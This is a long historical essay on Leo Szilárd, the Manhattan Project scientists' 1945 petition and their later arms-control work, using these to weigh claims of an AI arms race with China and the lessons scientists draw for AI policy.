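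Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, could not see how this followed from the history. He wrote that the atomic scientists had used their power very effectively, but for the wrong goal, because they were mistaken about the facts. Belfield replied that scientists should not join the campaign for a sprint merely because it seems inevitable and they hope to have some influence over it, and that they don't have to stay once they learn that there is no race and nobody is listening to them. He mentioned Robert Oppenheimer, James Conant, Fermi and Hans Bethe, who strongly opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb in 1949, were overruled, and carried on working on it anyway.

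Shah's objection still holds for Szilárd in 1939. He gave up no power when he went to Einstein, and a scientist who strictly followed Belfield's advice about power could have done the same. The reply fits 1945 and 1949 better, when scientists had doubts but mostly stayed. Belfield thinks stopping a sprint is probably harder than not starting one, and pointed out that the United States did not slow its missile programme after 1961 either.

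### Can two stories show a tendency?

Another reader objected that Belfield had chosen two cases that supported his view and given little attention to those that didn't. The essay does mention that American analysts expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb, when it needed four years. But its three recommendations don't draw on this case, in which the analysts underestimated a rival instead of overestimating one.

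Belfield conceded most of this. He replied that the essay would be "quite clearly" inadequate as an argument for a general pattern, since it relied on quotations from two books and critics could say he had picked his cases by their outcome. He had wanted to give readers a memorable story, so that in a future crisis one of them might ask whether anybody had checked that the other side was really racing.

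Belfield had other examples. In the mid-1950s American intelligence believed the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States built a fleet of more than 2,500. The Soviet Union had 30 of its M-4 bombers in 1956 and only ever built 93, and they could not reach the continental United States. In the 1970s the Soviet Union made a similar mistake. It assumed that the Americans would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, and partly for that reason built the largest such programme in history, although President Nixon had already ended the American one. A commenter added the Japanese biological weapons programme, which supposedly began because Westerners were writing about the dangers of germ warfare and how to ban it. If that is right, it fits the idea of a warning that backfires better than either of Belfield's main cases.

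None of this shows how common such mistakes are, because Belfield was looking for them. He suggested some reasons to expect overestimates, including paranoia and an arms industry that profits from alarm, and said he would like someone to measure how common they are. Until someone does, his defence supports some of his advice better than the rest. Checking whether a rival is racing is useful whichever way people usually err. But a memorable story about imaginary races could lead someone to dismiss a real one, and a rule that demands high confidence before acting makes that more likely.

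### From the missile gap to an "AI gap"

In July 2022 Belfield and Christian Ruhl made the argument in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They applied it to talk in Washington of an "AI gap" with China, and pointed out that America and its allies still dominated the supply of advanced chips. Citing the engineer Missy Cummings, they warned that progress in AI is relatively easy to fake, so one country's pretence could lead others to spend heavily on pursuing abilities that nobody has. They judged the atomic scientists less harshly than the essay had, calling them "surely right" to sprint in 1942 given the intelligence available. The essay had named Einstein and Ellsberg as people who later called their involvement the greatest mistake of their life, and Belfield and Ruhl added Szilárd.

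The comparison became more pointed in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. For Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely went through the commission's 793-page report and found no evidence for Helberg's claim. The report's few mentions of AGI were all in the recommendations. Lovely, who linked to Belfield's essay, compared the claim to the missile gap. He argued that a report of that length should have contained the proof, but did not insist that China wasn't racing.

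Belfield hoped to discourage a sprint, but his argument has also been used to plan one. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considered how the US government could reduce the risks if it took over AGI development. She cites Belfield and Ruhl, and recommends that the people who assess China's progress be strictly separate from those building AGI, who might exaggerate that progress to justify going faster. This is sensible, but the missile gap suggests it wouldn't be enough. The Air Force had an obvious interest in more missiles, but the CIA, which would not operate any, agreed with its forecast in 1958.

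By October 2026 scholars of international relations had raised the same doubt. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see none of the secrecy and tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and note that the United States has allowed sales of some powerful chips to China. Their evidence is mostly about what China says and does in public, which is weaker than the kind Belfield asked for. They also think China may feel forced to race if Americans keep saying that it already is.

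### If the rival really is racing

Some people reject the backfire reading because they think the race is real and America should win it. The best-known of them is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in June 2024 that a healthy American lead would be good for safety because the leader could use part of it to make its systems safe. Rendall and colleagues answer that this assumes China would not start a war to prevent such a lead, and that Washington would use the lead for safety. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* accepts that there is a race, but estimates that the United States has about ten times China's computing power and argues that this margin leaves room for safety rules.

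Other arguments against racing don't depend on the rival staying out of the race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. In a reply to Lovely, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asked what the United States would do with a lead of a year or two once the Chinese government had seen that AGI was possible and begun its own crash programme. Gwern thought the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked the same question when it became clear that Germany and Japan had no real rival projects. Contributors to Lawfare object that AI has no finish line comparable to planting a flag on the Moon.

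Katja Grace worked through a simple version of the problem in December 2022, in AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI*. She seems to cite Belfield in a note, where she says she has heard that the piece develops the same theme but hasn't read it. In her model, two sides each decide whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a side that builds alone takes ten units from the other. She then adds a chance that building destroys everything, which costs each side ten. One side's average results are as follows:

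| Who builds | No chance of doom | 50% chance of doom | Certain doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| This side only | +9 | −1 | −11 |
| The rival only | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both sides | −1 | −6 | −11 |

If there is no chance of doom, building is the better choice whatever the rival does, which is why an ordinary arms race is so hard to stop. With these payoffs, that remains true until the chance of doom reaches 45 per cent, and from 90 per cent building is always worse. In between, at 50 per cent for example, the best choice is to copy the rival. Grace made the numbers up, so the exact thresholds mean little, but a mistake about the rival changes the best choice only in this middle range. There, a side that wrongly believes the other is building will build too, which gives the other a good reason to follow.

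Grace also argued against the arms-race analogy in *Time* in 2023. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026), she granted that AI developers are going fast and say they are racing, but denied that going fast was clearly good for them, even on purely selfish grounds. Belfield's advice to check whether a rival is racing can't settle that question, because the prize may not be worth winning even if the rival is.

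## The reading as dissent: the petition, the film Oppenheimer and arms control

After Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, nobody on the Manhattan Project could still believe they were racing Hitler to the bomb, but the work continued. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) reports that few people at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that assembled the bombs, asked whether they should go on. The physicist Richard Feynman admitted near the end of his life that in the rush he forgot to think about why he had joined. At the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, the main problems were largely solved, so people had time to discuss what the bomb would mean after the war. The younger scientists held seminars on it, although the Army had ordered them to meet only in twos and threes.

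The dissent reading begins with the people who objected before the bombing. Their story seems discouraging because the bombing happened anyway, but how discouraging it should be depends on what they asked for and why they didn't get it.

### Byrnes and the Franck Report

In a memorandum he wrote for Roosevelt in March 1945, Szilárd argued that the bomb might leave the United States worse off. An enemy could destroy American cities without aircraft by smuggling a few bombs across the long coastline in peacetime, trucking them into the cities and setting them off later. Szilárd, the chemist Harold Urey and Walter Bartky of the Chicago laboratory took this argument to James Byrnes in May. Byrnes was worried about the Soviet hold on Eastern Europe and thought an American bomb would make the Russians more manageable, and Szilárd said on the way out that the two of them should have swapped countries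 and careers at birth.

Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had meanwhile set up the Interim Committee to advise on atomic energy. On 1 June it recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. Four physicists served on its scientific panel: Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos; Enrico Fermi; Ernest Lawrence; and Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory.

Ten days later a committee of seven in Chicago, including Szilárd, completed the Franck Report, named after its chairman, James Franck. Its argument was mostly about the years after the war. The committee argued that America could not keep the science to itself, so other countries would get the bomb too, and only an international agreement could prevent an arms race. America would lose the trust needed for an agreement if it made a surprise attack with such an indiscriminate weapon. The committee therefore wanted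 to reveal the bomb by exploding it somewhere uninhabited. Mian (2019) explained in a lecture to American physicists that the report allowed for using the bomb on Japan if the demonstration failed, but only with the approval of the United Nations and the American public.

Compton sent the report to Stimson with a covering memo. Byers thinks he meant it to blunt the report's effect. In the memo, Compton assured Stimson that the scientific panel would look at the matter, and wrongly said that the report had left out two considerations. Four days later the panel answered that it could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

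### What the petition asked for

Szilárd wanted to put the moral case to the president directly. The first version of his petition, dated 3 July and reproduced in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, is angrier than the later one. It calls atomic bombs a means for "the ruthless annihilation of cities" and says that American bombers over Japan were already using methods that Americans had condemned when Germany used them on England. It asks the president to rule that the United States would not use atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". Fifty-nine people in Chicago signed this version, but Szilárd never submitted it and rewrote it to win more support.

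The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), is dated 17 July, the day after the first test explosion. It leaves out the passage about American bombing and concedes that America might eventually be "forced to resort to" atomic bombs. It asks Truman not to use them unless the government has published in detail the terms it would impose on Japan, and Japan, knowing those terms, has refused to surrender. Even then, it asks him to make the decision himself, taking the moral responsibilities into account.

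The final version also has a longer warning about an arms race. Szilárd wrote in both drafts that the first nation to use the bomb might open the door to "devastation on an unimaginable scale". In the final version he added that if rival powers acquired such weapons without any control, American cities would be in continuous danger of sudden annihilation. He argued that America's lead obliged it to show restraint, and that failing to do so would make it harder to bring the new weapons under control. Szilárd often described the petition as purely moral, which fits the first draft better than the one he sent.

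The petition asked the government to publish its surrender terms. It didn't ask the government to tell Japan about the bomb or demonstrate it, although people usually describe the petition as a demand that America warn Japan first. Szilárd said in 1960 that a demonstration had not been the real issue, since forcing an end to the war by threatening violence was just as immoral as using violence. He thought America should have negotiated. He and J. J. Nickson were the only members of Franck's committee who signed the final petition.

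This wording matters because the Allies published the Potsdam Declaration on 26 July, setting out terms for Japan, and the Japanese government did not accept them. Truman could have read the petition on 1 August and replied that he had already done most of what it asked. Szilárd could have answered that the declaration wasn't detailed enough, since it did not say what would happen to the emperor. They would then have been arguing over the drafting of a surrender offer, which doesn't fit the simple picture of scientists who said no.

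### Signatures, and a poll that everyone added up differently

Szilárd sent copies of the first draft to colleagues at other sites, with a letter that is probably the best statement of what he hoped to achieve. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he accepted that the chance of influencing events might be small, but still thought it important for many scientists to go "clearly and unmistakably on record". Many of them, he wrote, blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes and didn't accept the excuse that protest would have been useless. Those Germans would have risked their lives and liberty by speaking out, while the scientists risked only the displeasure of the people in charge.

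He underestimated the displeasure. On the same day General Leslie Groves, the Army officer who ran the Manhattan Project, wrote to Churchill's scientific adviser, Frederick Lindemann. According to *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*, Groves was looking for ways to take action against Szilárd. Officials later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", often with the dates when they left the project. Gene Dannen, who collects documents about Szilárd, concludes from these lists that the government used them to retaliate. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) says that most signers did not continue in weapons work after the war, some because they couldn't get security clearance and others because they objected to the work. Szilárd himself got off fairly lightly, but about twenty of his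 fellow signers were junior scientists or research assistants, who had much less protection.

Counts of the signatures range from 60, in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Living Legacy of Council Founder Leo Szilard* (2015), to more than 150, in Mitchell's *The First Nuclear Protest*. Howard Gest's *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* best explains the difference. Gest signed as a young chemist at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, and decades later went through the file at the National Archives. He counted 18 signatures on a version dated 13 July, 67 on the final Chicago version and at least 67 from Oak Ridge, about 152 altogether. Dannen lists 70 names on the Chicago version, including Szilárd's.

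The sheet Gest signed asked the government to describe and demonstrate the bomb before using it without restriction, and did not mention surrender terms, though he thought all the versions had essentially the same message. Like Gest, about half of the 150 scientists counted as signers of Szilárd's petition signed something closer to the Franck Report.

A poll gives a better idea of opinion in Chicago, because about two-thirds of the academic staff at the sections it covered took part. Farrington Daniels carried it out for Compton in July and reported the result in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (1945):

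| How to use the bomb | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In whatever way would bring surrender soonest at least human cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| A military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| An experimental demonstration in America with Japanese present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| A public demonstration, but no military use | 16 | 11% |
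| Keep the bomb secret and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who worked under Groves, added the first two rows and later wrote that 61 per cent favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. *U.S. News & World Report* added the second and third rows and found that 72 per cent favoured a demonstration first. Mitchell's figure of over 80 per cent for a demonstration seems to include the fourth row too. Almost half the voters chose the second option, and nobody can tell whether they pictured a bomb on an empty bay or on a naval base full of people. Still, a large majority wanted Japan to have another chance to surrender, and only 13 per cent wanted to rule out military use altogether.

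### Who stopped it

The petition did not get far outside Chicago. Eugene Wigner took it to Oak Ridge, where the military stopped people from passing it around because it implied that a bomb was nearly ready. At Los Alamos, Szilárd relied on Edward Teller, who consulted Oppenheimer and then did not circulate it. The journalist and historian Jennet Conant wrote that Oppenheimer forbade the petition there. Gest found no such ban and thought Oppenheimer had only talked Teller out of it. Teller later said he was ashamed of having given in, but Gest cites the historian Martin Sherwin's view that Teller may have agreed with Oppenheimer all along.

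Szilárd's colleagues pressed him to use official channels. On 19 July he reluctantly gave the signed sheets to Compton, in an envelope meant only for the person authorised to open the president's mail. Compton passed it to Nichols, who sent it to Groves on 25 July. Groves's office delivered it to Stimson's on 1 August, five days before an American aircraft bombed Hiroshima. Stimson's assistant George Harrison put the petition in a secret file.

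Most accounts, including those by the museum, Gest and Mitchell, blame Groves for delaying the petition or keeping it from Truman. The thirteen days it took to reach Stimson's office support them. But a covering letter by Nichols that Gest found recommended sending the papers on to the president "with the proper comments", because this would make it easier to keep the scientists within proper channels. Gest thinks the letter reflected Groves's views. If so, Groves was slow to forward the petition but officially favoured letting Truman see it.

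Stimson's side decided not to send the petition. Captain Gordon Arneson, who kept the Interim Committee's records, explained the decision in a memorandum in May 1946. He wrote that the proper authorities had already settled the question, that the scientists had been able to give their views through the scientific panel, and that the president was out of the country. The last reason is weak, since a courier had taken Groves's long report on the test explosion to Potsdam in July. Gest and the museum say that Stimson was also in Europe when the petition arrived, but Gest also gives 30 July as the date of Stimson's return. Arneson does not name the person who decided, so nobody can say for certain whether Stimson saw the petition.

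Szilárd blamed himself, at least in fiction. In "My Trial as a War Criminal", a story he published in 1949, the Russians occupy New York and try him for his part in the bomb. He offers the petition in his defence. The prosecutor has it struck from the record because Szilárd should have known better than to give it to the head of the project instead of sending it to the president. Wellerstein (2014) points out in *Leo Szilard, war criminal?* that Szilárd was serious about the moral questions in the story.

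### Would it have mattered if Truman had read it?

Other people who got their objections to the top of government also failed. Niels Bohr, among the most respected physicists in the project, met both Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 to argue for telling the Soviet Union about the bomb. Roosevelt listened sympathetically, but Churchill was angry, and in September the two leaders signed a note rejecting the idea. Ralph Bard, the under-secretary of the Navy, dissented from the Interim Committee's advice to use the bomb without warning. He resigned, and then told Truman in person that the naval blockade made an invasion unnecessary. An engineer named Brewster wrote a letter against using the bomb that reached Stimson. According to *The Amazing Saga of Manhattan Project Engineer*, Stimson was impressed and urged the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, to read it, but neither man seems to have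 mentioned it at the Interim Committee's meeting on 31 May.

Truman told his adviser Clark Clifford that he had considered a demonstration and decided it wouldn't be enough. This is a later recollection, and a president has good reason to claim he considered every option. Still, the officials around him had already heard most of what the petition said. Gest never seriously believed the petition would prevent the bombing, though he had hoped it might affect the choice of targets. He agreed with Barton Bernstein that by 1945 the project had too much momentum to stop. In March, Groves had told the under-secretary of war that failing to use the bomb would badly damage the reputation of everyone who had authorised the work.

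Szilárd did not expect to succeed either. If his aim was to go on record, he achieved it, but the government kept the petition and the names of its signatories secret until 1958. When he tried to publish it after the bombing, Groves's office had it reclassified. In a three-page letter to Szilárd, also stamped secret, an officer guessed that this was because readers might conclude that there had been dissension in the project. People could still learn that some scientists had objected, because Stimson mentioned in a 1947 magazine article that some had wanted only a demonstration, and Szilárd described the petition in his 1949 story.

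### Nolan's film

Christopher Nolan's *Oppenheimer* (2023) gives Szilárd a small part, in which he appeals to Oppenheimer to help prevent the bomb's use on Japan. Oppenheimer wants nothing to do with the petition and reminds Szilárd that his and Einstein's letter to Roosevelt got everyone into this. This short exchange contains both the backfire reading and the dissent reading. The film gives more time to David Hill, another of the 70 signers, mainly because he testified in 1959 against Lewis Strauss, the official who had helped ruin Oppenheimer.

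Nolan encouraged people to connect the film with AI. Quartz reported that, at a panel in New York on 17 July 2023, he said technology experts had told him they were having their "Oppenheimer moment" and looked to Oppenheimer's story for guidance. He wanted companies to accept accountability for what their algorithms do, and found the prospect of AI controlling nuclear weapons terrifying. The software engineer Alan Cooper had already used the phrase "Oppenheimer moment" in a 2018 speech, to describe the moment when people realise that others have misused their well-meant product.

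Oppenheimer is an odd choice as a guide to dissent. In June 1945 he was on the panel that rejected the Franck Report, and he told Stimson that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in political and military problems. His doubts became public after Hiroshima. Edward Markey, a senator from Massachusetts, says in *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger* (2023) that America ignored Oppenheimer's warnings about nuclear weapons and rushed to build and deploy them. That is fair if he means the hydrogen bomb, which Oppenheimer opposed in 1949, but the warnings that the government ignored before it used the atomic bomb came from scientists in Chicago.

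Conant, whose grandfather James Conant was a senior adviser to the project, does discuss the dissent in Chicago. In an article for Alta shortly before the film's release, she names Szilárd, Bohr and Franck as the most outspoken of the worried scientists. She compares the Franck Report with the March 2023 open letter in which more than 1,000 people, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. She suggests that in both cases people who understood a technology warned of an uncontrolled race, and others replied that stopping would help a rival. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, opposed the pause because it would "benefit China".

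The comparison works well for the arguments but less well for the people making them. Franck's committee of project scientists wrote a secret report to their own government about a weapon that was almost ready. The best-known signatories of the 2023 letter wrote in public, mostly about companies they didn't work for, and wanted to stop systems that nobody had yet trained. They spoke up earlier in the technology's development and to a much larger audience, but they had less inside knowledge and no obvious way to enforce a pause, as Conant herself says.

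She draws a harsher lesson for Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has compared his company's ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The government stopped listening to Oppenheimer soon after it had his invention, and in 1954 it took away his security clearance.

Szilárd was fading from the story long before Nolan made the film. His biographer William Lanouette called him "a shadowy figure" in a 2011 lecture, *Einstein and Szilard in Princeton*, and said he was essential to the progress of nuclear science. When people replace him with Oppenheimer, whose story is mainly about remorse, they lose the example of someone who objected while the decision was still open.

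### Were the scientists powerless?

Michael Posner, who directs a centre for business and human rights at New York University, does name Szilárd. *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* (Posner, 2026) begins with the 1939 letter, which Posner says led to the Manhattan Project. In his account, the scientists of that time understood the risks better than anyone and could see that the science was moving faster than society's ability to set moral limits, but they felt powerless because they had no authority to impose limits themselves. He sees today's AI engineers in the same position, racing to build a technology while raising alarms about it.

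This describes Szilárd in July 1945 quite well. It is less true of the project as a whole, since by Byers's account most people at Los Alamos weren't asking such questions. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) concludes nearly the opposite, that scientists have considerable influence and agency and therefore a serious moral and political responsibility.

Both can be right, because the scientists' power depended on when they used it. Szilárd had seen this in the 1930s, when he tried to organise a scientific boycott of Japan over its attack on China. Mian quotes a 1934 letter in which Szilárd says that "a mere protest" by scientists would not be of much value, but that a pledge by leading scientists to boycott Japan might be. In 1945 he could only protest, because the Chicago laboratory had finished its main work and the government could drop the bombs without further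 help from the people who signed. A refusal to work would have had to come earlier and from many people at once, because when Joseph Rotblat left alone in 1944, the work went on without him.

Erik Torenberg of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz thinks scientists and their companies should not have this kind of power at all. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026) starts from the film's scene in which Oppenheimer confesses to Truman that he has blood on his hands. Truman mocks him and says that people in Hiroshima care about who dropped the bomb, not who built it. Torenberg points out that everyone in the scene assumes the government decides how to use the weapon.

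He then imagines that they couldn't. In this scenario, a private company called McBombalds, which makes fast food and weapons, has built the bomb. Oppenheimer, who runs the company, calls Truman to report a successful test, and Truman says he will buy the two bombs in stock. Oppenheimer agrees to a demonstration for Japanese observers in an uninhabited place but not to an attack on a city. Oppenheimer offers a bomb that disarms itself over populated areas, while his company keeps its own arsenal without that restriction. Torenberg thinks this is roughly the world we live in if AI is as powerful as Anthropic believes. He was writing during a dispute over Anthropic's reluctance to give the US government the military access it wanted. He argues that the choice is now whom to trust with such weapons, no longer whether to build them, and that anyone who objects to the government must explain why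 somebody else deserves that power. He doesn't claim that the government will always use it well.

Torenberg never mentions Szilárd, but he gives his imaginary Oppenheimer the Franck Report's proposal, which the real Oppenheimer rejected. The scientists who made the real proposal had no bombs and claimed no right to withhold them. Szilárd's petition asks Truman to "exercise your power as Commander-in-Chief". Torenberg therefore has a strong argument against a company that keeps a veto over the government, but it doesn't apply to scientists who tell the government it is about to make a mistake.

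His argument also assumes that the person with the authority to decide hears the objections. In 1945 officials decided for Truman that he didn't need to hear them. Someone who agrees with Torenberg about who should decide has more reason to want a petition like Szilárd's to reach that person. Posner's worry also remains, since a scientist whose only right is to be heard may still feel impotent.

### What the arms-control work achieved

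Szilárd lived nearly nineteen years after Hiroshima and had more success in them than in the summer of 1945. The first and clearest case was the defeat of the May–Johnson bill, which the War Department backed in October 1945. The bill would have given the armed forces a large say in atomic energy and set heavy penalties for breaking secrecy. Scientists from the project's laboratories lobbied against it, and Congress dropped it. In August 1946 Truman signed an act that put atomic energy under a civilian commission.

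Gest calls Szilárd one of the leaders of this effort, which seems fair, though many others took part. The victory was also limited, because the new law kept strict secrecy and the civilian commission went on building bombs. By Mian's figures, the American arsenal reached more than 30,000 weapons in the late 1960s. Gest also credits Szilárd with leadership in establishing international control of nuclear weapons, which was the Franck Report's main goal, but the talks on it failed.

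In May 1946 Szilárd proposed to Einstein that they set up an Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists to explain the bomb to the public. Einstein signed a letter, written partly by Szilárd, that asked for a million dollars and said the only hope of control lay in the "aroused understanding and insistence" of the world's peoples. Mian says the public response was compelling, but the arms race still began.

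The Pugwash conferences lasted much longer, and people often credit them with helping to prepare the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Rotblat in 1995. Szilárd was an energetic participant, but the conferences would very probably have happened without him. They grew out of a manifesto by Bertrand Russell and Einstein, and Rotblat did most of the organising.

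His conversation with Khrushchev in 1960 is harder to judge. The two men discussed a hot line between Moscow and Washington, and the governments set one up in 1963. But other people were proposing one at about the same time, and the Cuban missile crisis gave both governments a much stronger reason to want it. Szilárd may have made Khrushchev more receptive, but there is no good way to tell.

The Council for a Livable World is the achievement most clearly Szilárd's own. He suggested a lobby for peace in 1952 and founded one ten years later. He had concluded that neither "the sweet voice of reason" nor campaign money would move politicians alone, but that the two together might. In 1962 the council's supporters gave money to George McGovern, who won a Senate seat in South Dakota by 597 votes. With a margin that small, almost any help could have been decisive. The council still exists, and its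 sister organisation, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes it as one of the first political action groups to focus on arms control. Its effect on the number of nuclear weapons is much harder to measure than its effect on McGovern's election.

This record would seem useful to people who work on AI policy, since they can already lobby, talk informally with a rival's scientists and educate the public. Yet few of them seem to hold it up as a model. Mian does so at length, but for physicists who oppose nuclear weapons. Glaser comes closest in the 2025 lecture, where he asks "What would Szilard do?" and uses AI and robotics as one of his two main examples. His answers include forming a community of scientists, designing technologies that are hard to turn to military use, and borrowing from nuclear inspections to build robots that can prove their good intentions. He also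 explains why this may be harder now. Governments paid for and controlled nuclear technology, whereas private companies pay for much of today's technology. Civilian and military versions of nuclear technology also usually looked different, while the same code can often serve both purposes.

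## Did Szilárd foresee the bomb or guess well?

Szilárd foresaw the bomb only if he predicted it for good reasons. The story of the traffic light can't settle this, because he told it decades later, when everyone knew how things had turned out. His patent papers are better evidence because he wrote them in 1934 and 1935, before anyone knew of fission, and his mistakes are still in them.

### What he claimed in 1934

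Szilárd's central claim was that if one neutron can trigger a reaction that releases more than one neutron, a large enough mass of the right material will keep the reaction going and can explode. But he didn't know of any such reaction. Wellerstein told Grace that Szilárd was imagining something like artificial radioactivity, in which a neutron makes an atom radioactive and the atom then gives off another neutron, or maybe two. Physicists at the time expected a nucleus to gain or lose a particle or two, and almost none thought it might break apart.

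Szilárd worked out the consequences of his condition rather well. In a typed draft, *Transmutation of chemical elements*, he treated neutrons as spreading through a material like a gas, and wrote the equation D·d²(*rs*)/d*r*² + A·*rs* = 0, where *s* is the density of neutrons at a distance *r* from the centre. D measures how quickly neutrons spread and equals *aw*/3, where *a* is the average distance between collisions and *w* is the neutrons' speed. A is the rate at which each neutron produces new ones and equals *w*/(*af*), where *f* is the average number of collisions needed to produce one new neutron.

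Szilárd applied this to a hollow shell, but a solid ball is simpler. Neutron production balances escape when the ball's radius is π*a*√(*f*/3). If neutrons travel 5 centimetres between collisions (*a*) and need twelve collisions to produce a new one (*f*), the critical radius is about 31 centimetres. Just below the critical size, he wrote, a weak source could produce a thousand times as many neutrons as it supplied. Above it, the material would explode. He also saw that surrounding the material with water or lead would reduce the critical size, because some of the escaping neutrons would bounce back.

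None of this depends on which element the ball is made of, and so it survived the discovery that he had been looking at the wrong ones. His ideas about the fuel did much worse:

| What Szilárd proposed | How it turned out |
|---|---|
| Uncharged particles can carry the reaction | Right |
| The material has a critical size | Right |
| Above that size it can explode | Right, given a suitable material |
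| Beryllium could release extra neutrons and keep the reaction going | Wrong: the reaction uses up energy |
| Uranium and thorium might work | Right about uranium, for the wrong reason |
| Clusters of two or four neutrons can carry the reaction | Unsupported: such clusters fall apart almost at once |

Szilárd based one of his main examples on the last idea. In it, carbon absorbs a double neutron and gives off a single one, then beryllium absorbs the single neutron and gives off a double. Each particle produces only one successor, so *k*, the average number of further reactions each reaction triggers, can't exceed 1 and the reaction can't grow. Even if double neutrons had behaved as he hoped, a full cycle would have released about a sixtieth of the energy of one fission. He also wrote, in one passage of the final specification from April 1935, that it was essential for two kinds of neutron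 to take part, which is false.

Szilárd's mistake about beryllium was more respectable, because he reasoned properly from bad data. According to the published masses, a beryllium nucleus was heavy enough to split into two helium nuclei and a neutron, and he supposed that a neutron might "tickle" it into doing so. Hans Bethe later discovered that the published mass of helium was wrong.

Szilárd's reason for suspecting uranium was poor. He noted that uranium and thorium emit alpha particles, which showed that their nuclei could release energy by breaking up. But many elements that emit alpha particles can't sustain a chain reaction, and thorium can't do so by itself. The passage naming the two elements appears in his first patent application, of March 1934, but not in the secret patent as finally published. People who have studied the papers disagree about who removed it.

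The Patent Office also had trouble with the text. The patent draughtsman W. J. Bowstead (1935) forwarded a list of the examiner's technical queries on five of Szilárd's applications. Some arose because the examiner did not know the word "neutrino" or the abbreviation for a million electronvolts, but others were fair. The examiner put Szilárd's assumed values into one of his equations and got a very different answer from Szilárd's. He also found the account of critical thickness unclear, and asked how a great many neutrons could emerge from a surface where their density was supposed to be zero. The answer is that the flow depends on how steeply the density falls towards the surface, but Szilárd had evidently not made this plain.

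### From Woolwich to the Admiralty

Szilárd said he wanted the patent kept secret because he had read Wells and knew what a chain reaction would mean. Assigning it to the government, he said, was the only way to stop the Patent Office from publishing it. He gave the same reason for the secrecy in a 1957 letter, where he wrote of his conviction that a working chain reaction could "set up violent explosions".

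Wellerstein thinks Szilárd wanted a secret patent mainly to draw attention to his idea. He explained to Grace that physicists of that generation had begun to patent their work so that any profits would go back into science. Szilárd already held many patents, but secret ones were unusual. Asking for secrecy guaranteed that military and technical people would examine the idea closely, and Szilárd hoped they would then pay for research. On this view, he never expected a patent to stop the Germans.

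The War Office had already turned Szilárd down once when his solicitors wrote in September 1935 to suggest a meeting. On 27 September he went to the Research Department at Woolwich and explained his ideas to the Director of Radiological Research. Coombes (1935), the Director of Artillery, replied on 8 October that there still appeared to be "no reason to keep the specification secret" as far as the War Department was concerned.

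This visit fits either explanation. Someone who wanted funding would have welcomed an hour with the army's experts, but someone who wanted only secrecy also had to convince them that there was something worth hiding. The evidence from Szilárd's other actions is just as mixed. He took the idea to the General Electric Company in England, which he probably wouldn't have done if he only wanted to hide it. But in 1935 he proposed to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. The simplest reading is that he wanted the British to know and the Germans not to, and the secret patent seemed to offer both.

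Lindemann's support was decisive. AI Impacts quotes Grace's finding that the Admiralty accepted the patent in February 1936, helped by a letter from him, after Szilárd had pointed out that foreign powers might use such bombs. Szilárd asked for no money in return. The Patent Office accepted the specification in March and kept it unpublished.

MIRI concluded that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military. The Admiralty had agreed to keep the patent on file, which did not commit it to any research. Keeping the patent secret could not keep the technology secret, because the patent lacked the one fact a bomb-maker would have needed, and chemists in Berlin found that fact without Szilárd's help and published it. The patent stayed secret until 28 September 1949, five days after President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. Because patent offices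 don't act that quickly, the timing was probably a coincidence.

### Visionary or crank?

In May 2014, Wellerstein published a blog post titled "Szilard's chain reaction: visionary or crank?" He had already told Grace that Szilárd was "half-crank and half-visionary", and wondered if a visionary might just be "a crank who later turns out to be correct".

Wellerstein argues that there was no good reason in 1934 to think Szilárd's idea would work, since no experiment supported it. After 1939 the patent looks brilliant, but only to readers who pick out the neutrons and the critical size and pass over the double neutrons and the beryllium. Historians don't read Fermi so selectively. They remember that he mistook the fragments of split uranium for new, heavier elements and even named two of them. Wellerstein wants to judge both men by the same standard.

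In the comments, a reader who knew Szilárd's papers well challenged this argument. The reader said that the physicists who ignored Szilárd had not seen his patent applications, so the mistakes in them can't explain the physicists' lack of interest. The reader also pointed out that a sensible inventor drafts a patent as broadly as possible to keep rivals from working around it, and that some of what looks like confusion may be ordinary caution.

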